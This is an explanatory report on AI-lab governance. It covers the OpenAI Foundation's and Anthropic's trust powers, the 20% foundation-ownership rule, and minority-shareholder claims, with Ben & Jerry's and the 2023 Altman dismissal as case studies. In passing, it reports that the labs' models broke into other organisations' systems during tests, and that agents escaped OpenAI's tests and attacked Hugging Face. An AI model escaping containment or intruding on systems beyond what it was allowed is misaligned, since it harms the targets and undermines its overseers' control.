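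The states had more leverage in 2025, when they could delay a restructuring that OpenAI had to complete by the end of the year to receive all of SoftBank's money. But OpenAI would now be asking Bonta's office for easier terms while that office is suing it, and Bonta would probably want something in return. A settlement of the lawsuit could even tighten the terms, for example by requiring permanent staff for the safety committee. A later attorney general might be more willing to relax them.

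Campaigners want the existing terms secured before any shares are sold. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. Bracy and Aguilar want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share offerings, to delay the listing until OpenAI has fully disclosed the risks of its governance.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust?

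Anthropic's trust is a Delaware purpose trust, so nobody has an automatic duty to enforce it on the public's behalf. In a 2023 article published soon after Anthropic introduced the trust, Yale law professor John Morley and two practising lawyers wrote that the trust agreement gives the power to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. They did not specify the share or the period.

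Stockholders are an odd choice to enforce a trust that is supposed to resist commercial pressure. They might sue if the trustees ignored investors' interests, but they have less reason to sue trustees who are too easy on the company. If the test counts all shares rather than votes, Amazon and Google might qualify, since each owns around 14% of Anthropic and sells it computing power. Anthropic could sue the trustees too, but its board would normally make that decision, and the trustees choose most of the board.

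Suppose the trustees left a board seat empty for two years so that the founders could get their way. A member of the public who feared a dangerous model could not sue. An AI safety charity could sue only if it belonged to a large enough group of long-term stockholders. The company would be unlikely to complain if its managers benefited from the vacancy.

An attorney general would have a role if a court decided that the trust was really charitable, but the argument that it is looks weak. Its goal of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit sounds charitable, but the trust also has to take account of stockholders' financial interests, and a charitable trust cannot exist partly to serve private investors.

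Attorneys general can still act against Anthropic as a company. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, though that would be far too drastic a response to a passive trustee. California's can enforce the state's AI safety law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. He could also try the nuisance claim he has brought against OpenAI, because Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. None of these powers would let either attorney general make the trustees fill a seat or replace a careless director.

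### The 20% rule

In 1969 Congress restricted how much of a business a private foundation may own, because it was concerned that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their businesses while charity received little. The limit is usually 20% of the voting stock, including shares held by the foundation's insiders, such as its directors, large donors and their families. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, would be far over the limit in the United States.

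The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can allow another five. Since 2018 a foundation has been able to own a whole company if it did not buy the shares, the company gives all its profits to charity, and the donor's family does not run it. Congress wrote this exception with the actor Paul Newman's food company, Newman's Own, in mind.

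The rule applies only to private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. Public charities, including schools, are exempt, which is how the Hershey Trust can keep 79% of the votes in its company. Aprill writes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity despite its new name.

If the Foundation lost that status, the rule would threaten its control. Its original 26% stake would be six percentage points over the limit, not counting the Class N share or insiders' holdings. The stake was worth $130 billion at closing, so the excess would be worth $30 billion. The first tax is 10% of the excess each year, or $3 billion. A foundation that still fails to sell the excess in time owes a further tax of 200% of it, or $60 billion.

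Tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and OpenAI's Class N share gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint them. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still exceed the limit on voting stock. To comply, it would have to give up control of the board.

The Foundation would have one promising defence. The limit does not cover a business that directly carries out a foundation's charitable purpose, and the Foundation could argue that OpenAI exists to make AI benefit humanity. The IRS might object that OpenAI's investors can now earn unlimited profits. The defence would weaken if the Foundation began to treat OpenAI mainly as a source of money for grants.

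A private foundation also has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so the Foundation might have to spend around $10 billion a year, ten times the minimum it planned in March 2026. Stricter rules on deals with insiders would apply too, and could cover some of the company's dealings with its own directors.

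Large dividends could eventually put the Foundation's status as a public charity at risk. One common way to qualify is to get at least a third of total support from the public or government over five years. A charity with at least 10% can also qualify if it shows that it actively seeks public support. Dividends count towards total support but not public support. If the Foundation relied on this test and received $100 million of public support and $950 million in dividends, the public share would be only 9.5%. Gains from selling shares count towards neither, so the Foundation could raise money from sales without endangering its status.

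## What can minority shareholders claim against a controlling trust or foundation?

Minority shareholders have a good claim when a controlling trust or foundation takes money from the company for itself, but a weak one when it gives up profit for a purpose that the company disclosed before they bought their shares. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs most such disputes.

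### What buyers of Class A agreed to

Anthropic warned its public investors at length. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, highlights its warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. In an early copy of the filing, which The Straits Times described in September, Anthropic added that its structure could lead to decisions that go against its financial interests, even over the long term, and lower the value of Class A shares. A buyer who later objects to such a decision would struggle to argue that the risk was undisclosed.

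The founders' votes were also in place before the public bought shares. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares Anthropic's seven drafts and finds no founder share in the first. Anthropic added one, Class F, in a later draft and planned to issue it immediately before the offering. By contrast, Cloudflare's founders tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing, and shareholders sued them. The newsletter advises founders to put control in the charter before listing and accept that the share price will reflect it.

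A charter can also determine where shareholders sue. Many Delaware companies send claims about directors' duties to the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, and claims about a prospectus to the federal courts. A&O Shearman's *California Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2025) reports that a California court enforced the carmaker Rivian's federal-court clause and dismissed a suit that investors had filed in state court. If Anthropic's charter has such a clause, investors could still bring claims about a prospectus, but only in federal court. Delaware requires companies to let shareholders bring claims about directors' duties in the state's courts, so Anthropic could not force those claims into private arbitration.

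### When a controller owes duties

A controlling shareholder may generally vote as it likes and has no duty to sell its shares, even if every other shareholder wants to accept the offer. Hershey's outside shareholders lost an estimated $1.85 billion when the 2002 sale collapsed, but they would therefore have had little basis to sue the trust merely for keeping its shares.

A controller owes duties when it uses its power to direct the company. Eddie Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a liquidation plan. In 2024 the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses votes in this way must not harm the company or its minority shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert met that standard because he honestly and reasonably believed the plan would destroy value, but the court held him liable for underpaying shareholders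 in the buyout that followed. Anthropic's trustees would probably face the same standard if they removed a director during a dispute over a model.

A stricter test, called entire fairness, applies when a controller stands on both sides of a deal or gets something that other shareholders do not. The defendants must then show both fair dealing, which covers the deal's timing, who negotiated it and what shareholders knew, and fair price, which covers its economic terms. Judges can rarely decide these points without a trial, so defendants may find it worth paying to settle even a doubtful claim.

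Delaware made the fairness test easier to avoid in March 2025, when it amended section 144 of its corporation law. Under earlier rulings, a controller could avoid the test only with approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders. Now either approval is enough, unless the controller is buying out the public shareholders. The committee must have at least two disinterested directors and the power to negotiate and reject the deal. For a shareholder vote to qualify, the deal must be conditional on the vote, and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders must be in favour.

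The amendments also protect controllers from damages for carelessness, including gross negligence, but not from damages for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit.

A shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy challenged the amendments after Clearway bought assets from its controller. He argued that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's constitutional power and had unlawfully applied the new rules to earlier deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026.

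### Which bodies count as controllers

The amended section 144 recognises three kinds of controlling stockholder:

- someone with most of the votes in general director elections, or most of the votes for directors who make up a board majority
- someone with a right, by contract or otherwise, to have a board majority of their own choosing elected
- someone with at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority holder

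The table applies this definition to the bodies described so far, as if Delaware law covered all of them.

| Holder | Position | Controlling stockholder? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, one of them subject to challenge | Very probably |
| Founder LLC | 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote | Probably |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | Yes |
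| Hershey Trust | 79% of votes | Yes |
| Novo Holdings and the Carlsberg Foundation | About 77% of votes in each company | Yes |
| Tata Trusts | About 66% of votes, but nominates only a third of the board | Yes |
| KPN's protective foundation in 2013 | Half the votes minus one, with no role in management | No |
| Microsoft at OpenAI | 27% of ordinary shares | No |
| Amazon and Google at Anthropic | About 14% each, without general votes | No |

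Anthropic claims an exemption from a Nasdaq rule on the ground that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It would therefore be awkward for the trust to argue in court that it cannot elect a majority because it freely chooses only three directors, and the nominating committee and employees can contest the fourth.

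Founder LLC's status as a controller is less certain, because its share has no vote on the trust's four directors. A court would have to decide whether voting on the other three makes the share stock that votes "generally" in director elections. If it does, Anthropic has two controllers, and both have duties.

The one-third voting minimum matters most for the labs' suppliers. Shareholders might suspect Amazon of using its computing contracts to get favourable terms from Anthropic, but Amazon could not be a controlling stockholder on its own with less than one-third of the votes, however much leverage those contracts gave it.

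### Directors delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic's directors hold back a model for six months because they think it is dangerous, and shareholders claim that the board gave safety too much weight.

The claim might have some merit in an ordinary Delaware company. In 2010 the Court of Chancery ruled against the controllers of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, who had adopted a poison pill to preserve its community-minded culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly rejected increasing the company's value for stockholders. Public benefit corporations exist partly to avoid that result.

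Shareholders who sue over how a company balances profit and public benefit must together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought 24,097 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost more than $20 billion. OpenAI's shareholders still need 2%, worth about $10 billion at the valuation when its restructuring closed, but a listing would let far smaller investors sue.

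Meeting the threshold is much easier than winning. Delaware treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who had read the test results and had no private reason to delay would almost certainly meet that standard. Owning shares is not by itself a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a mistake in balancing also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under a charter clause that protects directors from damages.

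Courts are reluctant to second-guess a board even when the special rules for public benefit corporations don't apply. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) describes a shareholder who sued after a biotech company abandoned its listing. The court dismissed the case in June 2026, partly because disagreeing with a board does not show that it acted in bad faith. It also dismissed a claim that the former chair had resigned to help create a deadlock, since directors are normally free to resign. That ruling would make it hard to sue an Anthropic director whose resignation left the board tied three to three.

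Shareholders who won damages would also gain little, because the money would normally go to the company. If directors had to repay Anthropic $1 billion, an investor with $2 million of shares would benefit by about $1,800. Lawyers who work for a share of the recovery have a stronger reason to bring such a case.

At OpenAI, the complaint would be even less likely to succeed. Its directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, so they would be following the certificate if they ignored the lost revenue.

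A claim that the board was too careless about safety could be stronger. Delaware directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, which makes such a failure harder to prove. But the potential losses are large, and International Business Times reports Anthropic's warning that it could not insure against all the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. The risk of such a suit gives directors a financial reason to be careful even when the trust is passive.

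### The controller approves a deal that benefits itself

The OpenAI Foundation needs cash for its grants and could get it by selling shares back to the company. Suppose OpenAI paid $11 billion for shares worth $10 billion. The Foundation would receive the $1 billion overpayment but bear about a quarter of it through its remaining stake. The other shareholders would lose roughly $740 million.

This is a controlling stockholder transaction, and OpenAI would struggle to form a committee to approve it because all nine of its directors also sit on the Foundation's board. They would owe duties to both buyer and seller, so a court would probably not treat any of them as disinterested. OpenAI could appoint new directors from outside the Foundation, or ask the other shareholders to vote, in which case Microsoft's 27% stake would carry 36% of the votes that counted. If OpenAI did neither, the Foundation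 and the directors would have to prove that the price was fair, and in this example they would lose. The overlap between the two boards, which critics see as a threat to the mission, is also a legal risk for the Foundation whenever it does business with the company.

At Anthropic, the trust is unlikely to make such a deal because it owns nothing that would rise in value. The trustees could still benefit themselves, for instance by having the company fund charities they run. The company is more likely to make a deal with its founders, such as buying a start-up they own. Anthropic could ask two or three of the trust's directors to negotiate it. Under the 2025 amendments, nomination or election by an interested party does not by itself show that a director is biased. Shareholders would need to find a closer connection, such as a business partnership or a large debt.

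A company in this position can protect most deals by setting up a proper committee, so a careful controller will rarely lose. If a court did find a deal unfair, it could cancel the deal or make the controller repay the money, but the controller would keep its votes.

### The charter weakens Class A

Anthropic's board would have to propose any charter amendment before the founders could approve it with their 50.1% of the votes. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote when an amendment adversely changes that class's powers, preferences or special rights. Cutting Class A to half a vote per share would therefore require a separate Class A vote. If the founders owned a tenth of Class A and voted in favour, they would need about 44% of the remaining Class A shares to pass the amendment.

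Class A holders may get no separate vote if the amendment changes another class instead. If it raised Class F from 50.1% to 60% of the general vote, Class A's portion would fall from 49.9% to 40%, but each Class A share would still carry one vote, as the charter provides. Delaware courts have generally held since the 1940s that a change in a class's relative position does not trigger a class vote. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court also read the rule narrowly in cases against Fox and Snap, holding that the right to sue officers for damages was not a special right of any class.

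Shareholders would have a stronger claim if they argued that the amendment benefits only the founders. Anthropic would then need approval from a disinterested committee or the disinterested shareholders, or would have to prove that the change was fair. The trust's directors could vote against the amendment on the committee, or stop the board from proposing it.

A controller who already has the votes can still expect to be sued for changing the share structure. In October 2026 Meta announced a dividend of non-voting shares that would help preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control, and a shareholder sued within days. The Legal 500 expects Meta to do better than Cloudflare because Zuckerberg's votes were already in the charter. However, Meta, then called Facebook, dropped a similar plan in 2017 days before a trial. Anthropic's founders don't need such a dividend, because new shares cannot dilute Class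 F, but they would need an amendment to keep Class F once too few founders remained.

### The prospectus misdescribed who decides

If the trustees had secretly promised Anthropic's founders never to elect a director who would oppose them, and the prospectus presented the trust as independent, buyers could sue under section 11 of the Securities Act, the federal law on share offerings. They would have to show a false statement or omission that mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that Anthropic meant to deceive them.

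Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. It can reduce the damages by proving that the share price fell for other reasons. If the news pushed the share price $10 below the offering price and buyers of all 1.127 billion shares had valid claims, the damages could reach $11.3 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but its current shareholders, including many of the people suing, would bear the cost.

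Buyers on the open market must also trace their shares to the misleading registration statement, under a 2023 US Supreme Court ruling in a case against the software company Slack. This is hard for Anthropic's shareholders because some employees could sell shares from the first day of trading, so shares from the offering soon mixed with others that may not have come under the same statement. People who bought in the offering itself have a clearer case. Both groups must sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the problem, and within three years of the offering.

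Minority shareholders have little basis for a claim over the prospectus if it accurately describes the founders' votes and the trust's directors. Anthropic is more vulnerable on the stockholder override, because investors could reasonably want to know how they can end the trust's powers. Leaving out details of the override would matter most if its terms differed sharply from what the prospectus implied.

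### The Danish rule on undue advantage

Danish law has a broader rule and fewer procedures. Neither the shareholder meeting nor the board may make a decision that clearly gives a shareholder, or anyone else, an undue advantage at the expense of the company or its other shareholders. The rule applies whether or not the party that benefits controls the company, so a court doesn't have to settle that question first.

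If Novo Nordisk overpaid the Novo Nordisk Foundation for a business, other shareholders could ask a court to set the decision aside. They usually have three months to challenge a resolution. Under Danish law, a shareholder who harms the company intentionally or through gross negligence can also owe damages. Delaware has protected controllers from damages for gross negligence since 2025.

The rule would not have helped the investors who disliked Novo Nordisk's new board in 2025. Electing directors is an ordinary use of votes, and the Foundation received no payment at other shareholders' expense. The investors would have a better case if the Foundation's chair later used his position on the company's board to favour the Foundation.

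Danish law also limits how far a foundation can make other investors pay for its good causes. An amendment to the articles that reduces shareholders' right to dividends for the benefit of outsiders generally needs nine-tenths of the votes cast and of the capital represented. Novo's foundation has 77% of the votes, so it could not pass such an amendment alone.

Enforcement is harder than in Delaware. If the shareholder meeting releases directors from liability, the minority can generally pursue the company's claim only if holders of at least a tenth of the capital opposed the release. Norway's wealth fund, with 1.79%, would need a lot of support from other shareholders. The losing side also usually pays part of the winner's costs, which discourages speculative suits. India's law on oppression of minority shareholders gives judges wider powers, but the Mistry family still lost its challenge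 to the Tata trusts.

### Suits over the controller's seat

A successful claim over delays, deals, charter changes or the prospectus would not normally cancel Anthropic's Class T or Class F share, or OpenAI's Class N share. It would make control more expensive or stop the controller from extending it. To reduce the controller's existing power, a shareholder would have to challenge how it appoints directors or the rules that give it a veto.

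Delaware has a fast procedure for disputes about who lawfully sits on a board, and any stockholder can use it without meeting the $2 million threshold. Suppose Anthropic's trust removed its designated director without cause, and the nominating committee claimed that the employees should have voted first. Someone with a single Class A share could ask the Court of Chancery to decide. If the court found the removal invalid, the director would return and might give the founders' side a majority. The trust could then lose control of the board over a procedural mistake, even if it had good reasons for the removal.

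A shareholder could also attack the contract that lets OpenAI's safety committee halt a release, arguing that it takes decisions away from the company's directors, but this challenge would probably fail. The Court of Chancery accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it struck down an agreement giving the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many board decisions. Within months, however, Delaware changed the law to let companies give stockholders such approval rights by contract.

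Large, long-standing stockholders can also enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a LessWrong post from before the listing, relays advice that this power is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. On that reading, investors could sue trustees for ignoring the agreement, but not for choosing cautious directors.

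## Will people with no financial stake use their control, and use it well?

People with no financial stake used their control boldly at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both times they got roughly the opposite of what they wanted. Some critics conclude that such people are too weak to resist financial pressure, while others think they have too much freedom to do damage.

### Too little or too much

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. A shareholder might gain $2,000 by selling to a bidder that plans to make the company more profitable but more harmful, even though she would pay $50,000 to prevent the harm. If her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for $5 in her decision, so she sells. Directors who expect this may adopt the harmful strategy themselves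 to keep the bidder away.

Such a bid poses little threat to either AI lab, because outside shareholders cannot elect a majority of either board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, argues that the labs will drift towards profit anyway because of "superstakeholders". These are people and companies that the labs depend on and that also have a claim on future profits, such as engineers paid in shares, and cloud companies that invest in their own customers. The note also argues that Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to grow very loyal to their role, since they serve one-year terms and two of the first five soon left.

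Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar, reached a similar view soon after OpenAI's November 2023 crisis. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, he thinks conventional corporate governance is badly suited to AI's gravest risks because pursuing profit conflicts with society's goals. Board Agenda reports his advice that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, though he expects even creative structures to struggle.

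Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who can put a company's mission above investors' wishes. They accept that guardians may do too little, but they worry more than other critics that guardians will do too much. A company that wants profit can pay its directors in shares, but nobody knows how to tie a bonus to benefiting humanity. Investors can't replace the guardians either. Fried and Reiter therefore see a risk of "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission.

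### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made progressive causes part of its brand. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board on which nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors. Unilever would name the other two, one of them the chief executive.

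Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's finances and operations. The Ben & Jerry's board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and could block any use of the trademark that a majority reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. This division left plenty of room for dispute because some decisions, such as where to sell ice cream, are both social and commercial.

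The two sides kept their arguments private for two decades. The board later said in a court complaint that in 2008 it had persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. If that is right, the board protected part of the mission without a public fight.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Avi Zinger, who had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, could hardly comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this did not reflect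 its position.

Fried and Reiter think the board exceeded its mandate. The priorities agreed in 2000 concerned issues such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles described its mission as "nonpartisan". But the articles also mentioned eliminating injustices in "international communities", so the directors had some support in the text. OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity is at least as open to interpretation.

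### What the decision cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly, but add that it published disappointing results around the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives larger losses over a longer period. None of these figures measures the effect of the decision alone.

| Reported effect | What else could explain it |
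|---|---|
| Unilever lost almost $10 billion, or 6% to 7% of its value, over a very short period (Fried and Reiter) | Weak results and rising commodity costs |
| The shares fell 8% in the first week (Gioino) | The same results |
| Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months (Gioino) | Rising costs, and an unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business |
| State pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings (Gioino) | Other investors bought them, so the sales were not in themselves a loss |

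The announcement came on a Monday and the results that Thursday. The headline of the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes a 6% drop to commodity prices. If the results account for six of the eight percentage points lost that week, the other two are worth about $3 billion for a company valued at about $150 billion, and they include ordinary market movements. This estimate is crude because some investors may have reacted to the boycott only later. Fried and Reiter do not offer an event study like Klick and Sitkoff's for Hershey, so the decision's share of the loss is unknown, though it is probably well below $10 billion.

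Other consequences are easier to trace to the decision. Zinger sued, customers in Israel brought class actions, and at least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, is less clearly linked. He announced his retirement in September 2022, after the GSK bid had failed and the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had earlier advised him to end the boycott, had joined the board.

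### Unilever's answer

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream, under Hebrew and Arabic names, in Israel and the territories it captured in 1967. The board had wanted to end his earlier, renewable licence. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

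The board sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Under the settlement, as later amended, Unilever promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them directly. It also promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The directors got something for their cause, though not what they had set out to get. Unilever then refused Mittal's choices, and an arbitrator upheld the first refusal. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked its public statements about Israel.

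Some observers still thought the 2000 agreement had worked fairly well. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, concluded that the board's independent majority had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission much better than contractual promises had.

That majority was gone within a year. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to set a retroactive nine-year limit on independent directors, which ruled out Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees.

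Under the articles, only a majority of the independent directors could have one of their own removed. Magnum got round this by changing who was eligible to serve. An AI lab that wants to protect its guardians would therefore have to protect the eligibility rules as well as the removal rules.

The former directors are challenging the changes in court. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity, joined the case in March 2026 after its funding from the company stopped (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum replied that its changes were consistent with the merger agreement. On 21 August a federal judge dismissed major portions of the suit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Cohen said afterwards that the dispute was about "the heart and soul of Ben & Jerry's" (Wells-Spackman,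 *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026), though it has an obvious interest in discrediting her.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, had only minutes' notice. When OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

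Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. The board gave way within two days. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

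The directors said that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them. Press reports at the time said that some of them also thought he was commercialising the technology too fast. The new board later commissioned an independent review. It found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted his dismissal, as Stokel-Walker notes. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. Their testimony supports the review's emphasis on trust, but the jury did not have to decide why the board had dismissed him.

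The board's trust in the chief executive is also hard to separate from safety here. Fried and Reiter cite a report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety, even if no particular model has alarmed them.

Both groups of critics cite this episode. The Harvard Law Review note cites it as a case of staff and a powerful supplier overcoming directors who had no money at stake. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out investors and may also have made OpenAI less safe, because Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers later left, and some of them started competing companies. The damage to investors was only a risk, though, and within a year new investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion.

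OpenAI's directors were willing to act despite having no financial stake, so they do not seem to have lacked motive. They failed because they depended on people who did have a stake. They were also badly prepared, naming two interim chief executives in three days and issuing a public statement that did not say what Altman had concealed.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk offer little reassurance

Fried and Reiter think it would be a mistake for an investor in OpenAI to take comfort from the long history of foundation control at Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because the missions of those controlling bodies do not conflict with profit. Hershey's trustees would breach their duty to the school if they chose directors who sacrificed profit to other goals. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware company, so its directors have to put stockholders first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can fulfil its purpose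 of giving its company a "stable basis" by keeping control, and its other purposes all depend on dividends.

The OpenAI Foundation's mission may require it to stop a project that would make a lot of money. Hershey faced a similar conflict between financial gain and other interests in 2002. When its trustees tried to sell the company, investors were delighted, but the town and the attorney general opposed the sale.

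Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, there is very little evidence about how such guardians use their control. They acknowledge that Ben & Jerry's guardians worked tolerably well for two decades, and they don't claim that guardians always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

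Reuters is nearly a fourth case. Its guardians, who had no financial stake, let Thomson take it over in 2008 because Reuters needed money. They arguably did too little, though their powers were narrower than those of OpenAI's directors. The arrangement has lasted more than forty years without a comparable crisis.

### The case for a stockholder override

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough group of stockholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers, though the terms are unpublished. They expect the trustees, and the directors whom the trustees elect, to avoid provoking investors into doing this. They also expect investors to hold back when humanity really is at risk, because investors would agree with the directors or fear public criticism and government intervention. Fried told Gioino that guardians could then "push things in a certain direction,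 but they can't go too far".

This assumes that investors will recognise a real danger and have enough reason to prevent it. Suppose that releasing a model would add $50 billion to Anthropic's value but carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the gain. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, their expected loss is at most about $15 billion, so the release leaves them about $35 billion better off on average. They would have a financial reason to override trustees who were right to block it.

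A disaster would harm investors too, so many of them might vote for caution. But each has little influence over the result, like the shareholder facing a takeover bid. They would also see the lost revenue more clearly than the danger, because much of the evidence about a model would come from confidential tests.

Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little. An override probably wouldn't have helped in either of the failures they describe, either. OpenAI's investors had no override in 2023 and got their way in less than a week. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever owned all the shares, so a stockholder override would have let it dismiss the independent directors whenever it liked, and the 2000 agreement would have protected nothing. Anthropic has avoided a public crisis so far, but Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether the override is the reason.

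### When rivals have no guardians

Even a well-judged decision to hold back a model may achieve little if other labs carry on. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a guarded company gives up. Engineers could also take an abandoned project to a rival or start their own company. Gioino writes that Sutskever and Murati both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and that neither gave theirs guardians.

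Anthropic has changed its policy because of competition. It used to pause work on a model that it might class as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite.

The objection is strongest for dangers that any leading lab could create. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model two months later, holding a model back delays the danger by only two months. The objection is much weaker for accidents caused by a lab's own carelessness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's tests, and a guardian who had insisted on safer tests could have prevented that attack whatever other labs were doing.

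### What the controlling bodies did in 2026

The best evidence that a lab's controlling body has restrained it is still Zico Kolter's testimony that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee formally requested two delays. Those requests may date from before 2026. The committee's other documented task, overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, began only after the damage had occurred.

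Several of the year's other decisions had causes outside the controlling bodies. The federal government prompted both OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's suspension of access to its most advanced models in June. Fried and Reiter attribute Anthropic's new policy on pauses to competition and do not mention the trust in connection with it.

OpenAI has also closed four safety teams in roughly two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The last was its Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The Foundation's committee is supposed to oversee safety processes, so it had good reason to ask about the closures. It is unclear whether it objected.

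The best-documented acts of Anthropic's trust are its appointments of directors and trustees. Its directors may have influenced particular releases, but the prospectus does not make clear that such decisions must go to them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on a release. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

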